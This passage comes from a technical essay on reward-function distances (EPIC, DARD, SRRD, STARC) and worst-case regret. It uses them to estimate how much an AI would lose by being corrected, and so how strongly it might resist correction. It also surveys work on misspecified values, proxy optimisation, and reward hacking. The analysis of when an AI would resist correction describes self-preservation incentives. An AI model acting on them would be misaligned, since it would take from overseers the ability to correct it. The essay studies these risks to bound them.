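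They demonstrated this with eight states and rewards made of a constant plus random shaping, so the canonical reward should always have been zero. It was zero when the sample was complete, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.8 when about a third of the steps were missing and 7.4 when 77% were missing.

The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) from Nyanhongo and colleagues bases its averages on consecutive steps in the sample. These averages alone would not remove all the shaping, so the canonical form includes four more that cancel the remainder. Two of the four may still require steps missing from the sample, but the researchers chose them so that the sample should contain at least some of the steps they need.

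They also prove upper bounds on how much shaping can remain, relative to the largest possible canonical reward. The bound for SRRD is half that for DARD and a third of that for EPIC, provided few of the steps that could naturally follow one another are missing. This comparison somewhat favours SRRD, because the largest possible canonical reward grows with the number of terms in the formula, and SRRD has eight terms while the others have four.

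The experiments are more persuasive. Nyanhongo and colleagues sampled from pairs of equivalent reward functions in two simulations, so the correct distance was always zero. As the samples grew, SRRD's distances approached zero sooner than DARD's, which generally did so sooner than EPIC's. When agents could move only to neighbouring positions, samples covered less than 10% of all combinations, however many runs they included. EPIC then did hardly better than a plain correlation without canonicalisation, while SRRD remained much more accurate.

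They also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a reward function, by finding the most similar functions among labelled examples. The tests covered seven domains, including the video game StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward function in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. With StarCraft II game scores as rewards, SRRD identified the agent 76.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC. SRRD's advantage was usually smaller for reward functions inferred from behaviour, which may differ in ways other than potential shaping.

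SRRD makes better use of the steps in a sample, but it can't reveal an error like Mirage if the sample contains no steps near the misleading spot.

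## STARC: distances tied to worst-case regret

Skalse and colleagues designed Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) to bound regret as a share of the range, which EPIC's bound does not do. The tradeoff is that a STARC distance, unlike EPIC, depends on the environment. It compares two reward functions under one fixed set of rules about where each action leads, and it is zero exactly when both functions rank all policies in the same order under those rules.

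### Rewards that depend on luck

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved that two reward functions rank policies the same way in a given environment if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and *S′-redistribution* turns one into the other. EPIC already removes the first two. S′-redistribution changes how the reward for an action depends on the next state, s′, but keeps the average reward for that action the same.

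For example, the commuter values cycling on a dry day at 10. Suppose the ride were instead worth 20 if the next day is wet and 0 if it is dry. Half of all days are wet, at random, so the ride is still worth 10 on average and every policy has the same return as before. In a wetter climate the ride would be worth more than 10 on average, so EPIC, which is designed to work for every climate, treats the original and changed tables as different. With equal weight on every step, the EPIC distance between them is 0.63. The distance between the owner's table and version 1 of the app, which cycles in the rain, is only 0.43.

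Rewards for impossible steps are an extreme case. They never contribute to the average, so STARC ignores them completely.

### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

STARC is a family of distances that share three steps. The first is to rewrite both reward functions in a canonical form that removes shaping and S′-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues' main example is *value-adjusted levelling* (VAL):

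c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

E averages over the next states S′ that the action might lead to, which removes S′-redistribution. V(s) is the return from state s under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. Shaping changes V(s) by −Φ(s), and this change cancels shaping's effect on the reward. The result is how much better or worse an action is than leaving the choice to the fixed policy.

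If the commuter chose between bicycle and bus at random, the return under the owner's values would be 62 starting from a dry day and 58 starting from a wet one, or 60 on average. Cycling on a dry day therefore has a canonical reward of 10 − 62 + 0.9 × 60 = 2. The table gives the canonical rewards for the owner and both versions of the app.

| Day and journey | Owner | App, version 1 | App, version 2 |
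|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, bicycle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dry, bus | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Wet, bicycle | −2 | 0.5 | 47 |
| Wet, bus | 2 | −0.5 | −47 |

VAL removes version 2's preference for wet days, which EPIC counted, because the app can't change the weather.

The next step is to divide each canonical function by its *norm*, a measure of its overall size, so that scale no longer matters. The usual choice is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The last step is to measure the distance between the two results, again with a norm. The choice of norms affects how heavily rare, large errors count. If both steps use the L2 norm, the distance is 0 for equivalent functions, about 1.41 for unrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites.

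Geometry helps explain why this distance is related to regret. A policy's return is the sum, over all possible steps, of the reward for each step multiplied by how often the policy takes it, with later occurrences discounted. The environment determines which combinations of frequencies are achievable, and a reward function gives the direction to move among them to increase return. Up to constant factors, a STARC distance is the angle between two of these directions. If the angle is small, moving in one direction also makes progress in the other. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which uses a STARC distance scaled to lie between 0 and 1, notes that almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, or nearly at right angles.

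### What a small distance guarantees

Skalse and colleagues call a distance d *sound* if a small value guarantees low regret. Formally, there must be a constant U such that, for any reward functions R₁ and R₂ and any policies π₁ and π₂ with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁):

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

In words, if someone replaces π₁ with a policy that scores at least as high under R₂, the loss under R₁, as a share of the range, is at most U times the distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound.

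To apply this to correction, let R₁ be the AI's values R_A and R₂ the intended values R_H, and let π₁ be π_A and π₂ be π_H. The condition holds because no policy does better than π_H by the intended values. Therefore:

stake in correction ≤ U × range of J_A × d(R_A, R_H)

The argument from small error depends on this guarantee. The same limit applies even if developers don't manage to replace π_A with the best possible policy, as long as the replacement is no worse than π_A by the intended values. EPIC's original bound covered only the two optimal policies.

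However, soundness means only that some U exists for a given environment, and it could be large. If U were 1,000, a distance of 0.01 would limit the AI's loss to 10 times its whole range, which guarantees nothing because the loss can never exceed that range.

### A version in which U is 1

Skalse and colleagues also prove that the range of returns is itself a valid norm for canonical reward functions. Using it for both normalising and measuring gives a STARC distance with an especially simple bound. Let Ĵ_A and Ĵ_H be the returns divided by their respective ranges. The distance is then the range of the difference between them:

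d = max [Ĵ_A(π) − Ĵ_H(π)] − min [Ĵ_A(π) − Ĵ_H(π)]

where the maximum and minimum are over all policies π. Adding the human loss to the stake can't make the total smaller, so:

Ĵ_A(π_A) − Ĵ_A(π_H) ≤ [Ĵ_A(π_A) − Ĵ_A(π_H)] + [Ĵ_H(π_H) − Ĵ_H(π_A)]

= [Ĵ_A(π_A) − Ĵ_H(π_A)] − [Ĵ_A(π_H) − Ĵ_H(π_H)] ≤ d

The left-hand side is the AI's stake as a share of its range, so U is 1. The proof also gives a stronger result, that the AI's share and the humans' share add up to at most d. If the distance is 0.05, the two losses total at most 5%.

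At the railway junction, the calculation for the AI that rates a crash at 1.0 is:

| Outcome | Intended value ÷ 0.9 | Learned value ÷ 0.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.78 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.00 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The distance is 1.67 − 0.22, or about 1.44 out of a possible 2. The AI's stake is 0.17 of its range and the human loss is 1.00. They add up to 1.17, which is less than 1.44, so the bound holds. But a limit of 1.44 doesn't usefully constrain the stake, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

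Smaller errors give more useful limits. Suppose the AI rates the crash correctly but assigns a value of 0.95 instead of 0.7 to making only train 2 turn, so it makes train 2 turn. The AI's stake is 5% of its range and the human loss is 22%. The distance is 0.27, the sum of the two. The next table compares this case with the earlier ones.

| Case | STARC distance (out of 2) | AI's stake | Human loss |
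|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, AI overrates turning train 2 | 0.27 | 5% | 22% |
| Junction, AI rates the crash at 1.0 | 1.44 | 17% | 100% |
| Junction, AI rates the crash at 0.91 | 1.44 | 2% | 100% |
| Junction, AI wrongly expects a crash | 1.44 | 100% | 17% |
| Commuting app, version 1 | 1.00 | 20% | 50% |
| Commuting app, version 2 | 1.92 | 96% | 50% |

At the junction, a value below 0.1 for this distance guarantees that the stake is less than a tenth of the range. The EPIC distance would have to be about 0.001 to guarantee the same. But like the EPIC distance, this one can't show which side loses more, because the AI's stake is 2%, 17% and 100% in three cases with the same distance.

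### A large distance with nothing at stake

A distance is *complete* if a large value guarantees high regret somewhere. There must be a positive constant L such that, for any R₁ and R₂, there are policies π₁ and π₂ with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) and:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is complete as well as sound. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines the two results to show that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low regret.

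That is correct for worst-case regret, but it doesn't mean that a small *stake* requires a small distance. Soundness covers every pair of policies, including π_A and π_H. Completeness guarantees only that some pair has high regret, and that pair may include neither of them.

The robot that has to choose between three places shows the difference. Suppose it and its user value them as follows:

| Place | Intended values (R_H) | Learned values (R_A) |
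|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Both ranges are 1, and the differences between learned and intended values are 0 for A, −0.99 for B and 0.99 for C. The distance is therefore 1.98, almost the maximum. Yet both sets of values recommend going to A, so neither the robot nor its user would lose anything whether or not the robot was corrected. The high regret that completeness implies comes from replacing C with B, which is much better by the user's values and much worse by the robot's, but neither would choose B or C while A is available.

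A large STARC distance is therefore evidence that the two sets of values disagree strongly about something the AI can affect, but not that the AI has much to lose by being corrected. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that they use "a fairly strong definition of regret" and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

Requiring both soundness and completeness limits how much a distance can differ from STARC, because any two pseudometrics with both properties agree up to constant factors. These factors can still matter in practice, since a distance with U = 1 gives a much more useful guarantee than one with U = 1,000.

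A measure that considers only the best policies behaves differently. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a predictor that watches someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer trying different genres. One of its error measures, the *best-response distance*, is the return lost, under the learner's true rewards, when the policy that is best under the predictor's estimate replaces the optimal one. A single such loss is the AI's stake if R_A is the true reward function and R_H the estimate, and the human loss if the two are swapped.

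Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, a predictor can keep this error low just by assuming that the learner's last action in each state is the best one. But no method can guarantee a small error in the estimated rewards from watching such a learner. An observer may learn from good behaviour what an agent likes best but not how it rates everything else, and a STARC distance depends on both.

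### The case against EPIC

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC's bound compares regret with the wrong quantity, because the typical size of the AI's rewards can be very large even when its choices hardly affect its return. They prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment, so two reward functions can be almost identical by EPIC's measure while the regret is as high as possible.

Bets on the weather can produce this result. Suppose every dry-day bicycle ride comes with a bet that wins 100 if the next day is wet and loses 100 if it is dry. The winnings count as reward for both the owner and the app, but the app has otherwise learned the owner's table with every sign reversed. The bet is fair, so it doesn't affect which policies are best, and the app would lose its entire range if it were corrected. Yet the EPIC distance is only about 0.05, because the large rewards that the two functions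 share dominate the correlation. Bigger bets would bring it closer to zero. EPIC's bound still holds, but it limits the stake only to about 820, when the app's range is 40. The STARC distance is 2, the maximum, because canonicalising removes the bet.

EPIC can also be positive when two reward functions rank policies identically in *every* environment. Suppose only one action in one state is ever rewarded. The reward is 1 if the action leads to one state and a small positive amount if it leads to another, and a second reward function swaps the two amounts. Under both functions, a policy does better the more often it takes that action, wherever the action leads, but the EPIC distance between the two functions is positive.

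The canonical form used by DARD, the variant of EPIC that uses a model of the environment, may not rank policies in the same order as the original reward function, and nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD. Impossible steps can also affect the DARD distance. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, three states always follow each other in a circle, whatever the agent does. Two reward functions that are zero for every possible step but differ for impossible ones have a positive DARD distance there.

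However, EPIC is deliberately independent of the environment, because Gleave and colleagues wanted a bound that also holds in environments nobody has tried. STARC can put a lower limit on worst-case regret, which no distance can do across all environments, but only by fixing the environment, so its guarantees apply only in that environment.

Skalse and colleagues reply that this is not a serious limitation. VAL requires only samples of what happens after each action, and someone who wants to know how a reward function will perform in a new environment can take the samples there. They also describe similar distances that do not depend on the environment, with weaker guarantees. Sampling works well for a robot that moves between two existing factories, but it is less helpful for an AI that might gain abilities its developers have not foreseen, because the developers have nowhere to collect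 the samples.

### Tests in random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested how well different distances predict regret in small, randomly generated environments with 32 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions. Randomly generated reward functions are nearly always unrelated, so the researchers also created intermediate functions by moving from one to another in 16 equal steps.

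For each pair, they found the best policy under each function and calculated how much reward would be lost under each function if the other's best policy replaced its own, as a share of that function's range. They then averaged the two losses. If the functions are R_A and R_H, this is the average of the AI's stake and the human loss, so the test doesn't measure how well any distance predicts the AI's stake alone.

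The table shows the correlation with this average for several canonical forms, first with the L2 norm for both normalising and measuring, then with whichever pair of norms worked best.

| Canonical form | L2 norm for both | Best pair of norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 |

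With the L2 norm, STARC was clearly the best. Switching to the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, raised its correlation from 0.856 to 0.873. The VAL canonical form did better than EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. Skipping the normalising step was much worse than choosing the wrong canonical form, because without it even VAL's correlation was at most 0.171.

Nyanhongo and colleagues describe STARC's improvement over EPIC and DARD as marginal. The right-hand column partly supports this, since the gap between DARD and VAL shrinks to 0.012 when each has its best norms. But DARD and EPIC reached their best results with norms that weight each step by how likely it is to follow the action, so they relied on the same knowledge of the environment as STARC. They were also more sensitive to the choice of norms. One pair reduced the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052, whereas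 VAL's never fell below 0.7 once normalised. None of the 223 measures used the range of returns as its norm, so the version with U = 1 remains untested.

### A robot arm

In larger environments, researchers have to estimate STARC distances from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, a simulation where a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. They used VAL with the L2 norm and compared the standard reward function with four others. The right-hand column gives the distances an exact calculation should produce.

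| Reward function | Estimated distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard function with shaping added | 0.90 | 0 |
| Standard function plus a second, less important target | 1.26 | Should be small |
| Random | 1.38 | About 1.41 |
| Standard function with its sign reversed | 1.71 | 2 |

The order is correct, and Skalse and colleagues consider this good enough for ranking reward functions. They suggest the estimates are too high because the method adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive. But that doesn't explain why the estimate for the reversed function is too low. Estimation errors may instead make any two functions look less related than they are, which would pull every estimate towards 1.41.

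A guarantee requires the size of the distance, not just its place in a ranking. If this method puts two equivalent reward functions 0.90 apart, it can't confirm that an AI's values are close enough to the intended ones for the AI's stake to be small.

### Costs and later uses

Estimating V also takes time. It means evaluating a policy repeatedly until the values settle, which can take about as much computation as finding a good policy. In large environments it also requires training a neural network. Nyanhongo and colleagues call STARC's use of value functions "somewhat contradictory", because comparing reward functions directly was meant to avoid computationally intensive training. However, VAL requires the value of only one fixed policy, which can simply act at random. Nobody has to find the best policy for either reward function or let an agent pursue values that might be dangerous.

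STARC has so far been more useful for theory than for everyday evaluation. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses STARC to analyse how wrong assumptions about human behaviour distort the values an AI infers from that behaviour. The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* says STARC provides both an upper and a lower bound on differences in performance, but mentions only an upper bound for EPIC. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) still used EPIC, and found that repeatedly revising reward functions improved the trained agents without bringing the functions any closer to the benchmarks' own.

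Skalse and colleagues' proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, although researchers can still estimate the distances in continuous environments. The proofs also assume a single agent, a significant limitation for questions about correcting an AI, which involve at least two parties. The model can include developers as part of the environment if they respond to the AI in a fixed way. The proofs no longer apply if developers change their oversight based on what they expect the AI to do and the AI anticipates this.

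## Average error and largest error

Disagreement rates and EPIC both average errors over many situations. But a single large error can determine which outcome an AI's values rate highest, and an AI that optimises seeks out that outcome, as the agents trained on Mirage did.

### A thousand outcomes

Suppose an AI can bring about any one of 1,000 outcomes, which humans value at evenly spaced points from 0 to 1. Two possible AIs each disagree with humans about only one outcome. The first AI rates the humans' worst outcome at 1.001, just above their best. The second rates the humans' best outcome at 0.

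| | First AI (overrates the worst) | Second AI (underrates the best) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outcomes rated differently | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average error | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Pearson distance, equal weights | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Largest error | 1.001 | 1 |
| AI's stake in correction | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Human loss | 1 | 0.001 |

The first AI picks the humans' worst outcome, so humans lose everything if nobody corrects it. But the AI would lose only 0.001 in utility by being corrected. If it had a 50% chance of resisting successfully, it would resist only if doing so reduced its utility by less than 0.0005. The second AI picks the humans' second-best outcome, so correcting it hardly matters to them. But the AI would lose its entire utility range by being corrected, so with the same chance of success it would accept a loss of almost 0.5 to resist.

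The average measures are the same for both AIs, to the precision shown, so they can't determine either loss. They would be informative about an AI that chose outcomes at random, since it would encounter its error only once in 1,000 choices. Adding outcomes makes the averages more misleading. With N outcomes, the Pearson distance is about √(3/N), which is 0.0017 for a million outcomes, while the larger loss in each case stays at about 1.

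The version of STARC that uses the range of returns as its norm does detect the error. Its distance is 1.001 for both AIs, which is exactly the sum of the two losses, each as a share of its range. It works like a largest error because it takes a maximum over all policies, including the one that always picks the misjudged outcome.

### A limit that holds

A small largest error does guarantee that both losses are small. Suppose the learned and intended rewards differ by at most ε on every possible step. The returns of any policy under the two reward functions then differ by at most:

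ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

As before, the two losses add up to how much the AI overrates its own best policy plus how much it underrates the humans' best policy. Neither amount can exceed ε/(1 − γ), so:

stake + human loss ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

This limit is 2ε per step. Because neither loss can be negative, each is also at most 2ε per step. Alex Turner has stated this limit for the human loss.

Losses can come very close to the limit. Suppose humans rate outcome A at 0.60 and B at 0.51, while the AI rates A at 0.55 and B at 0.56. The largest error, ε, is 0.05. The AI picks B, so humans lose 0.09 by their own ratings, and the AI would lose 0.01 by its ratings if it were corrected. If humans instead rated B at 0.59 and the AI rated it at 0.64, humans would lose 0.01 and the AI would lose 0.09 if corrected. In both cases, the two losses add up to 2ε.

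This is the guarantee that the argument from small error needs, if ε is small compared with both the AI's range and what it would give up by resisting. But ε is hard to establish, because one misjudged outcome is enough to make the largest error large, and testers who check 100 of the 1,000 outcomes at random will miss it 90% of the time. Real systems have far more outcomes. Twenty railway switches with two positions each have 1,048,576 settings, and testers who checked 10,000 of them at random would miss a single misjudged setting 99% of the time.

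If testers knew that neither value function changed much between similar outcomes, they could test a grid of outcomes and infer the rest. But a grid with ten points along each dimension has 10 billion points in ten dimensions. There is also no known useful limit on how much a large neural network's output can change between similar inputs.

### Converting an average into a largest error

An average can limit the largest error if the tests cover every relevant outcome often enough. Suppose a misjudged outcome makes up a share 1/C of the tests and the error there is e. That outcome alone adds e²/C to the average squared error. If the average squared error is ε, then e can be at most √(Cε), and each loss can be at most twice that. (Here ε is an average of squares, unlike the ε above, and C stands for coverage, not for the cost of resisting.)

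For the two AIs above, C is 1,000 and the average squared error is about 0.001, so √(Cε) is about 1, roughly the size of the larger loss in each case. Even if the typical error is only 0.01, which makes the average squared error 0.0001, an outcome that makes up one test in 10,000 could be misjudged by as much as 1.

In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of this kind for systems that see a context, such as a prompt, and choose one action. They first subtract each function's average for the context, because an error that affects all the actions equally doesn't change the choice. A system that picks the action with the highest estimated reward then has a regret of at most 2√(C − 1) times its typical error. C is large if past data rarely include an action that the system might choose, so it plays a similar role to K in EPIC's bound.

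They also prove that no learning method can do better in general. For any method, they construct a case in which the best available reward function has an average squared error of ε and the expected regret is at least √(Cε)/48, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. The largest error in these cases is √(2Cε), so the regret is proportional to the largest error. The factor of √C arises because only the average error is known. As with disagreement rates, the average gives no limit if the tests leave out an outcome altogether.

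### Values that pass a test

Cross and colleagues ask how strict a test of the AI's values must be to rule out the worst cases. They call learned values *catastrophic* if the expected value for humans falls to its minimum as the AI's optimising power grows, regardless of the starting probabilities and the method of optimisation the AI uses.

In their first setting, the number of outcomes is finite and both value functions use a scale from 0 to 1. The test allows the two functions to differ on at most a share β of outcomes. If humans don't rate any outcome at 1, catastrophic values can pass whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of outcomes. To prove this, they take the human values and change only the rating of the worst outcome, raising it to 1. A stricter test would allow no disagreements, so only the intended values would pass.

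The threshold is higher if humans rate some outcomes 1, or perfect. If humans use at least three different ratings, catastrophic values can pass only if the test allows disagreement about every perfect outcome and one other outcome. With 1,000 outcomes, the threshold is 0.2% if one is perfect and 20.1% if 200 are.

This is because the scale stops at 1. An AI with only one disagreement can rate the humans' worst outcome as high as their best, but no higher. If it rates them equally, which one it brings about depends on how it breaks the tie. Humans might therefore get their worst outcome even though the AI would lose nothing by being corrected.

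To make disaster certain, the proof raises the value the AI assigns to the worst outcome to 1 and lowers the value it assigns to every perfect outcome to 0. The AI would then lose 1, the full range of its values, by being corrected. If the proof lowered the perfect outcomes only to 0.999, the human loss and the number of disagreements would be the same, but the AI would lose only 0.001 by being corrected. The disagreement rate and the human loss together therefore don't determine how much the AI would lose.

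The second setting is a continuous world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Value functions have no sudden jumps, and each reaches both 0 and 1 somewhere. The test now requires only that differences larger than a tolerance α have a probability below β. Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic values can pass this test for any human value function and any positive α and β, however small.

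For example, let the outcomes be the numbers from 0 to 1, and let humans value each number x at x. The test samples evenly and sets α and β to 0.01. Suppose the AI values x at 0.99x almost everywhere, which is within the tolerance. But the value it assigns falls from 1 to 0 between 0 and 0.004, and is back to 0.99x by 0.005. The AI's values differ from the humans' by more than the tolerance on less than 0.4% of the line, so it passes. Yet it most values 0, the humans' worst outcome, and would lose only 0.01 by being corrected.

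Even with better sampling, a small average error doesn't guarantee a small largest error. If humans have a single worst outcome, testers can rule it out by putting all the sampling weight on it, but the AI can still prefer a nearby outcome that is almost as bad.

### Possible and likely

Cross and colleagues stress that these theorems don't show how likely training is to produce catastrophic values. They describe the values in the continuous proof as "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural values that pass a strong test to be well aligned.

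Estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over the values that training might produce. Machine learning tends to favour simple functions, so one could give simpler value functions a higher probability. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language can make the probability of any function almost arbitrarily high or low. An estimate would need a language that reflects how real training works.

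*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) goes beyond an existence result. It measures closeness by how many bits of information the AI's objective contains about what its designers want. It then gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractically large number of bits. The result applies to objectives that score outcomes instead of actions, whether they come from human feedback or hand-written rules.

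Their main condition compares two ways of using an AI without telling it anything about human preferences. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and does little harm, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function rearranges the world into something humans would hardly recognise. Marklund and colleagues assume the second result is much worse than the first, and count an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the two.

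Someone who doubts that most goals lead a capable optimiser to ruin the world will therefore doubt the conclusion. The result also assumes that the objective never changes. It therefore gives humans a reason to want to correct an AI, but it doesn't determine how much the AI would lose.

### Leaving something out

Errors in values can be isolated spikes, but they can also leave out a whole component of human value, as in Yudkowsky's examples. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models the second kind. In the model, humans care about several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The AI's objective includes only some of the attributes.

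"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the AI could lower it to get more of something it values.

One of the paper's examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best policy sets each to 5, for a total of 20. An AI that values only revenue and engagement would raise those two to 7.07 each and reduce the other two to zero. The total would fall to 14.1, and humans would lose 29% of their range. Correcting the AI would reduce its own score from 14.1 to 10, which is also 29% of its range.

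The losses are not always equal. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), where 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. Humans value the sum of the two, so their best state has 3.32 of each. An AI that values only happiness pushes beauty to its lowest possible level. The table shows the results when that level is 0, as in Neth's example, and when it is lower.

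| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness the AI achieves | AI's stake | Human loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0.93 | 2.40 |
| −10 | 4.32 | 1.00 | 12.32 |
| −100 | 4.32 | 1.00 | 102.32 |

Sacrificing more beauty gains the AI almost nothing, so its stake never exceeds 1, but the human loss has no upper limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective can reduce human value without limit. For any level of human value, the states that resources allow and that reach this level must form a closed and bounded set. This means that changing the world too far in any direction must either exceed the available resources or lower human value below that level. If an omitted attribute can also fall low enough, optimisation eventually reduces human value below any given level.

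Neth argues that the condition is too weak because it doesn't guarantee that humans end up worse off than they started. For example, if beauty can't fall below 0, an AI that starts with 2 of each attribute raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Neth also argues that the condition is too strong because it excludes any human value function with a lowest possible value, even though optimising an incomplete objective can do harm in that case too. Neth prefers to assume that the best feasible states don't have all the omitted attributes at their minimum, which means an AI that minimises all of them must miss those states.

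In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, humans can solve the problem and gain if they keep replacing the AI's objective as the world changes. The AI in the model has no opportunity to refuse a new objective.

### Getting the trade-offs wrong

An AI could also value everything humans value but in the wrong proportions. Neth points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't cover this case, and Cross and colleagues study it in their third setting. In that setting, humans and the AI both value having more of every attribute, so the AI always ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where getting more of any attribute means giving up some of another.

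They prove that the worst such AI can bring human value down to that of the worst point on the frontier, but no lower. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It could still serve as many meals as possible and ignore satisfaction, because that is also a point on the frontier.

The size of the losses depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose humans value satisfaction twice as much as meals and the AI has these weights reversed. If the two attributes can add up to at most 1, humans would choose only satisfaction and the AI provides only meals, so each side's loss is half its range. If instead the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 1, the frontier is curved, both sides prefer a mixture, and each loss is 20% of the range.

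The losses can also be very unequal. With the straight frontier, suppose humans give satisfaction a weight of 1 and meals 0.99, while the AI gives satisfaction 0.01 and meals 1. The AI serves only meals, so humans lose 1% of their range, but the AI would lose 99% of its own range if it were corrected. If the two sets of values were swapped, humans would lose 99% and the AI would lose 1%.

Humans can lose everything only if the frontier includes the worst state. Cross and colleagues show that this requires the feasible states to have an unusual shape, such as a tilted rhombus. Other equally unusual shapes rule out any loss, because a single state is best for every attribute at once. For shapes between these extremes, including every attribute protects humans from the worst outcome but doesn't make either loss small.

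### Means treated as ends

People sometimes choose things they dislike because of what those things lead to, and an AI that learns from their choices may conclude that they want these things for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows how badly a small error of this kind can turn out, using an environment with three states:

- **A common state**, worth 0 per step, which takes a long time to leave.
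- **A means**, worth −1 per step, where the agent can stay as long as it likes.
- **An end**, which has a large reward but sends the agent straight back to the common state.

Suppose the end is worth 1,000 and an agent trying to leave the common state succeeds on one step in 1,000. A full cycle then takes 1,002 steps on average and earns 999, or about 1 per step, which is the best that humans can get. Suppose also that the AI has learned that the means is worth 50 per step instead of −1, an error of about 5% of the largest reward. It goes to the means and stays there, earning 50 per step by its own values but −1 by the humans' values, the worst average possible.

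The AI would earn only about 1.05 per step after correction, losing 98% of its range, so both losses are close to total. The 2ε bound still holds, but it allows a loss of 102 per step when the range of human returns is only about 2. The error is small compared with the largest reward but large compared with what any policy can earn on average, because no policy can reach the end often. A limit on the largest error guarantees nothing useful unless the error is small compared with that average.

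The paper proves a general version for this environment. Suppose the learned reward mixes the true reward with the *value* of each state, the future reward humans expect from it. Optimising this mixture produces the worst possible average, however small the share of value, if the end is rewarding enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

A common method for learning rewards can cause this confusion. It assumes that people judge a short sequence of events only by the rewards within it. If people compare single steps and also consider where each step leads, the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. In the three-state environment, this again produces the worst possible result.

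The theorem about small errors covers only this environment, and the paper says its definition of mixing is probably too strict for real systems. It suggests that the problem will arise more widely where high-reward states are hard to revisit, and where useful but unpleasant states are easy to stay in.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Another approach is to require that the AI's values never conflict with human values about which of two policies is better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *unhackable* if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. One function can still rate two policies equally when the other rates one of them higher.

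If the learned and intended values were unhackable, the AI and humans could not both have something to lose. If humans would lose something by leaving the AI uncorrected, they prefer π_H to π_A, so the AI can't prefer π_A to π_H, and its stake is zero. If the AI prefers π_A, humans must be indifferent between the two policies and would lose nothing if developers let it keep π_A.

This requirement is extremely strict. If an agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures of actions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Otherwise, the two returns increase in different directions, so some small change in behaviour improves one while reducing the other. The same is true if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the AI. Unless one function gives every policy the same return, any STARC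 distance above zero means that the two are hackable.

Useful unhackable pairs exist if the agent has a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, which its owner values equally. If the robot values only the attic and the bedroom, its values are unhackable. If it values only the attic, they are hackable, because it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while its owner prefers the opposite.

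However, even the robot that values only the attic would lose nothing by being corrected, because the owner's best policy is to clean all three rooms, including the attic. As with a large STARC distance, the disagreement need not be about π_A and π_H. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about the human side, warning that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". An AI learning to wash dishes might give a low score to a policy that would solve climate change, but it is very unlikely to come across that policy.

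## How the distance changes with what the AI can do

As an AI gains or loses options, the amount at stake in correcting it can change even if its values stay the same.

### When the favourite option disappears

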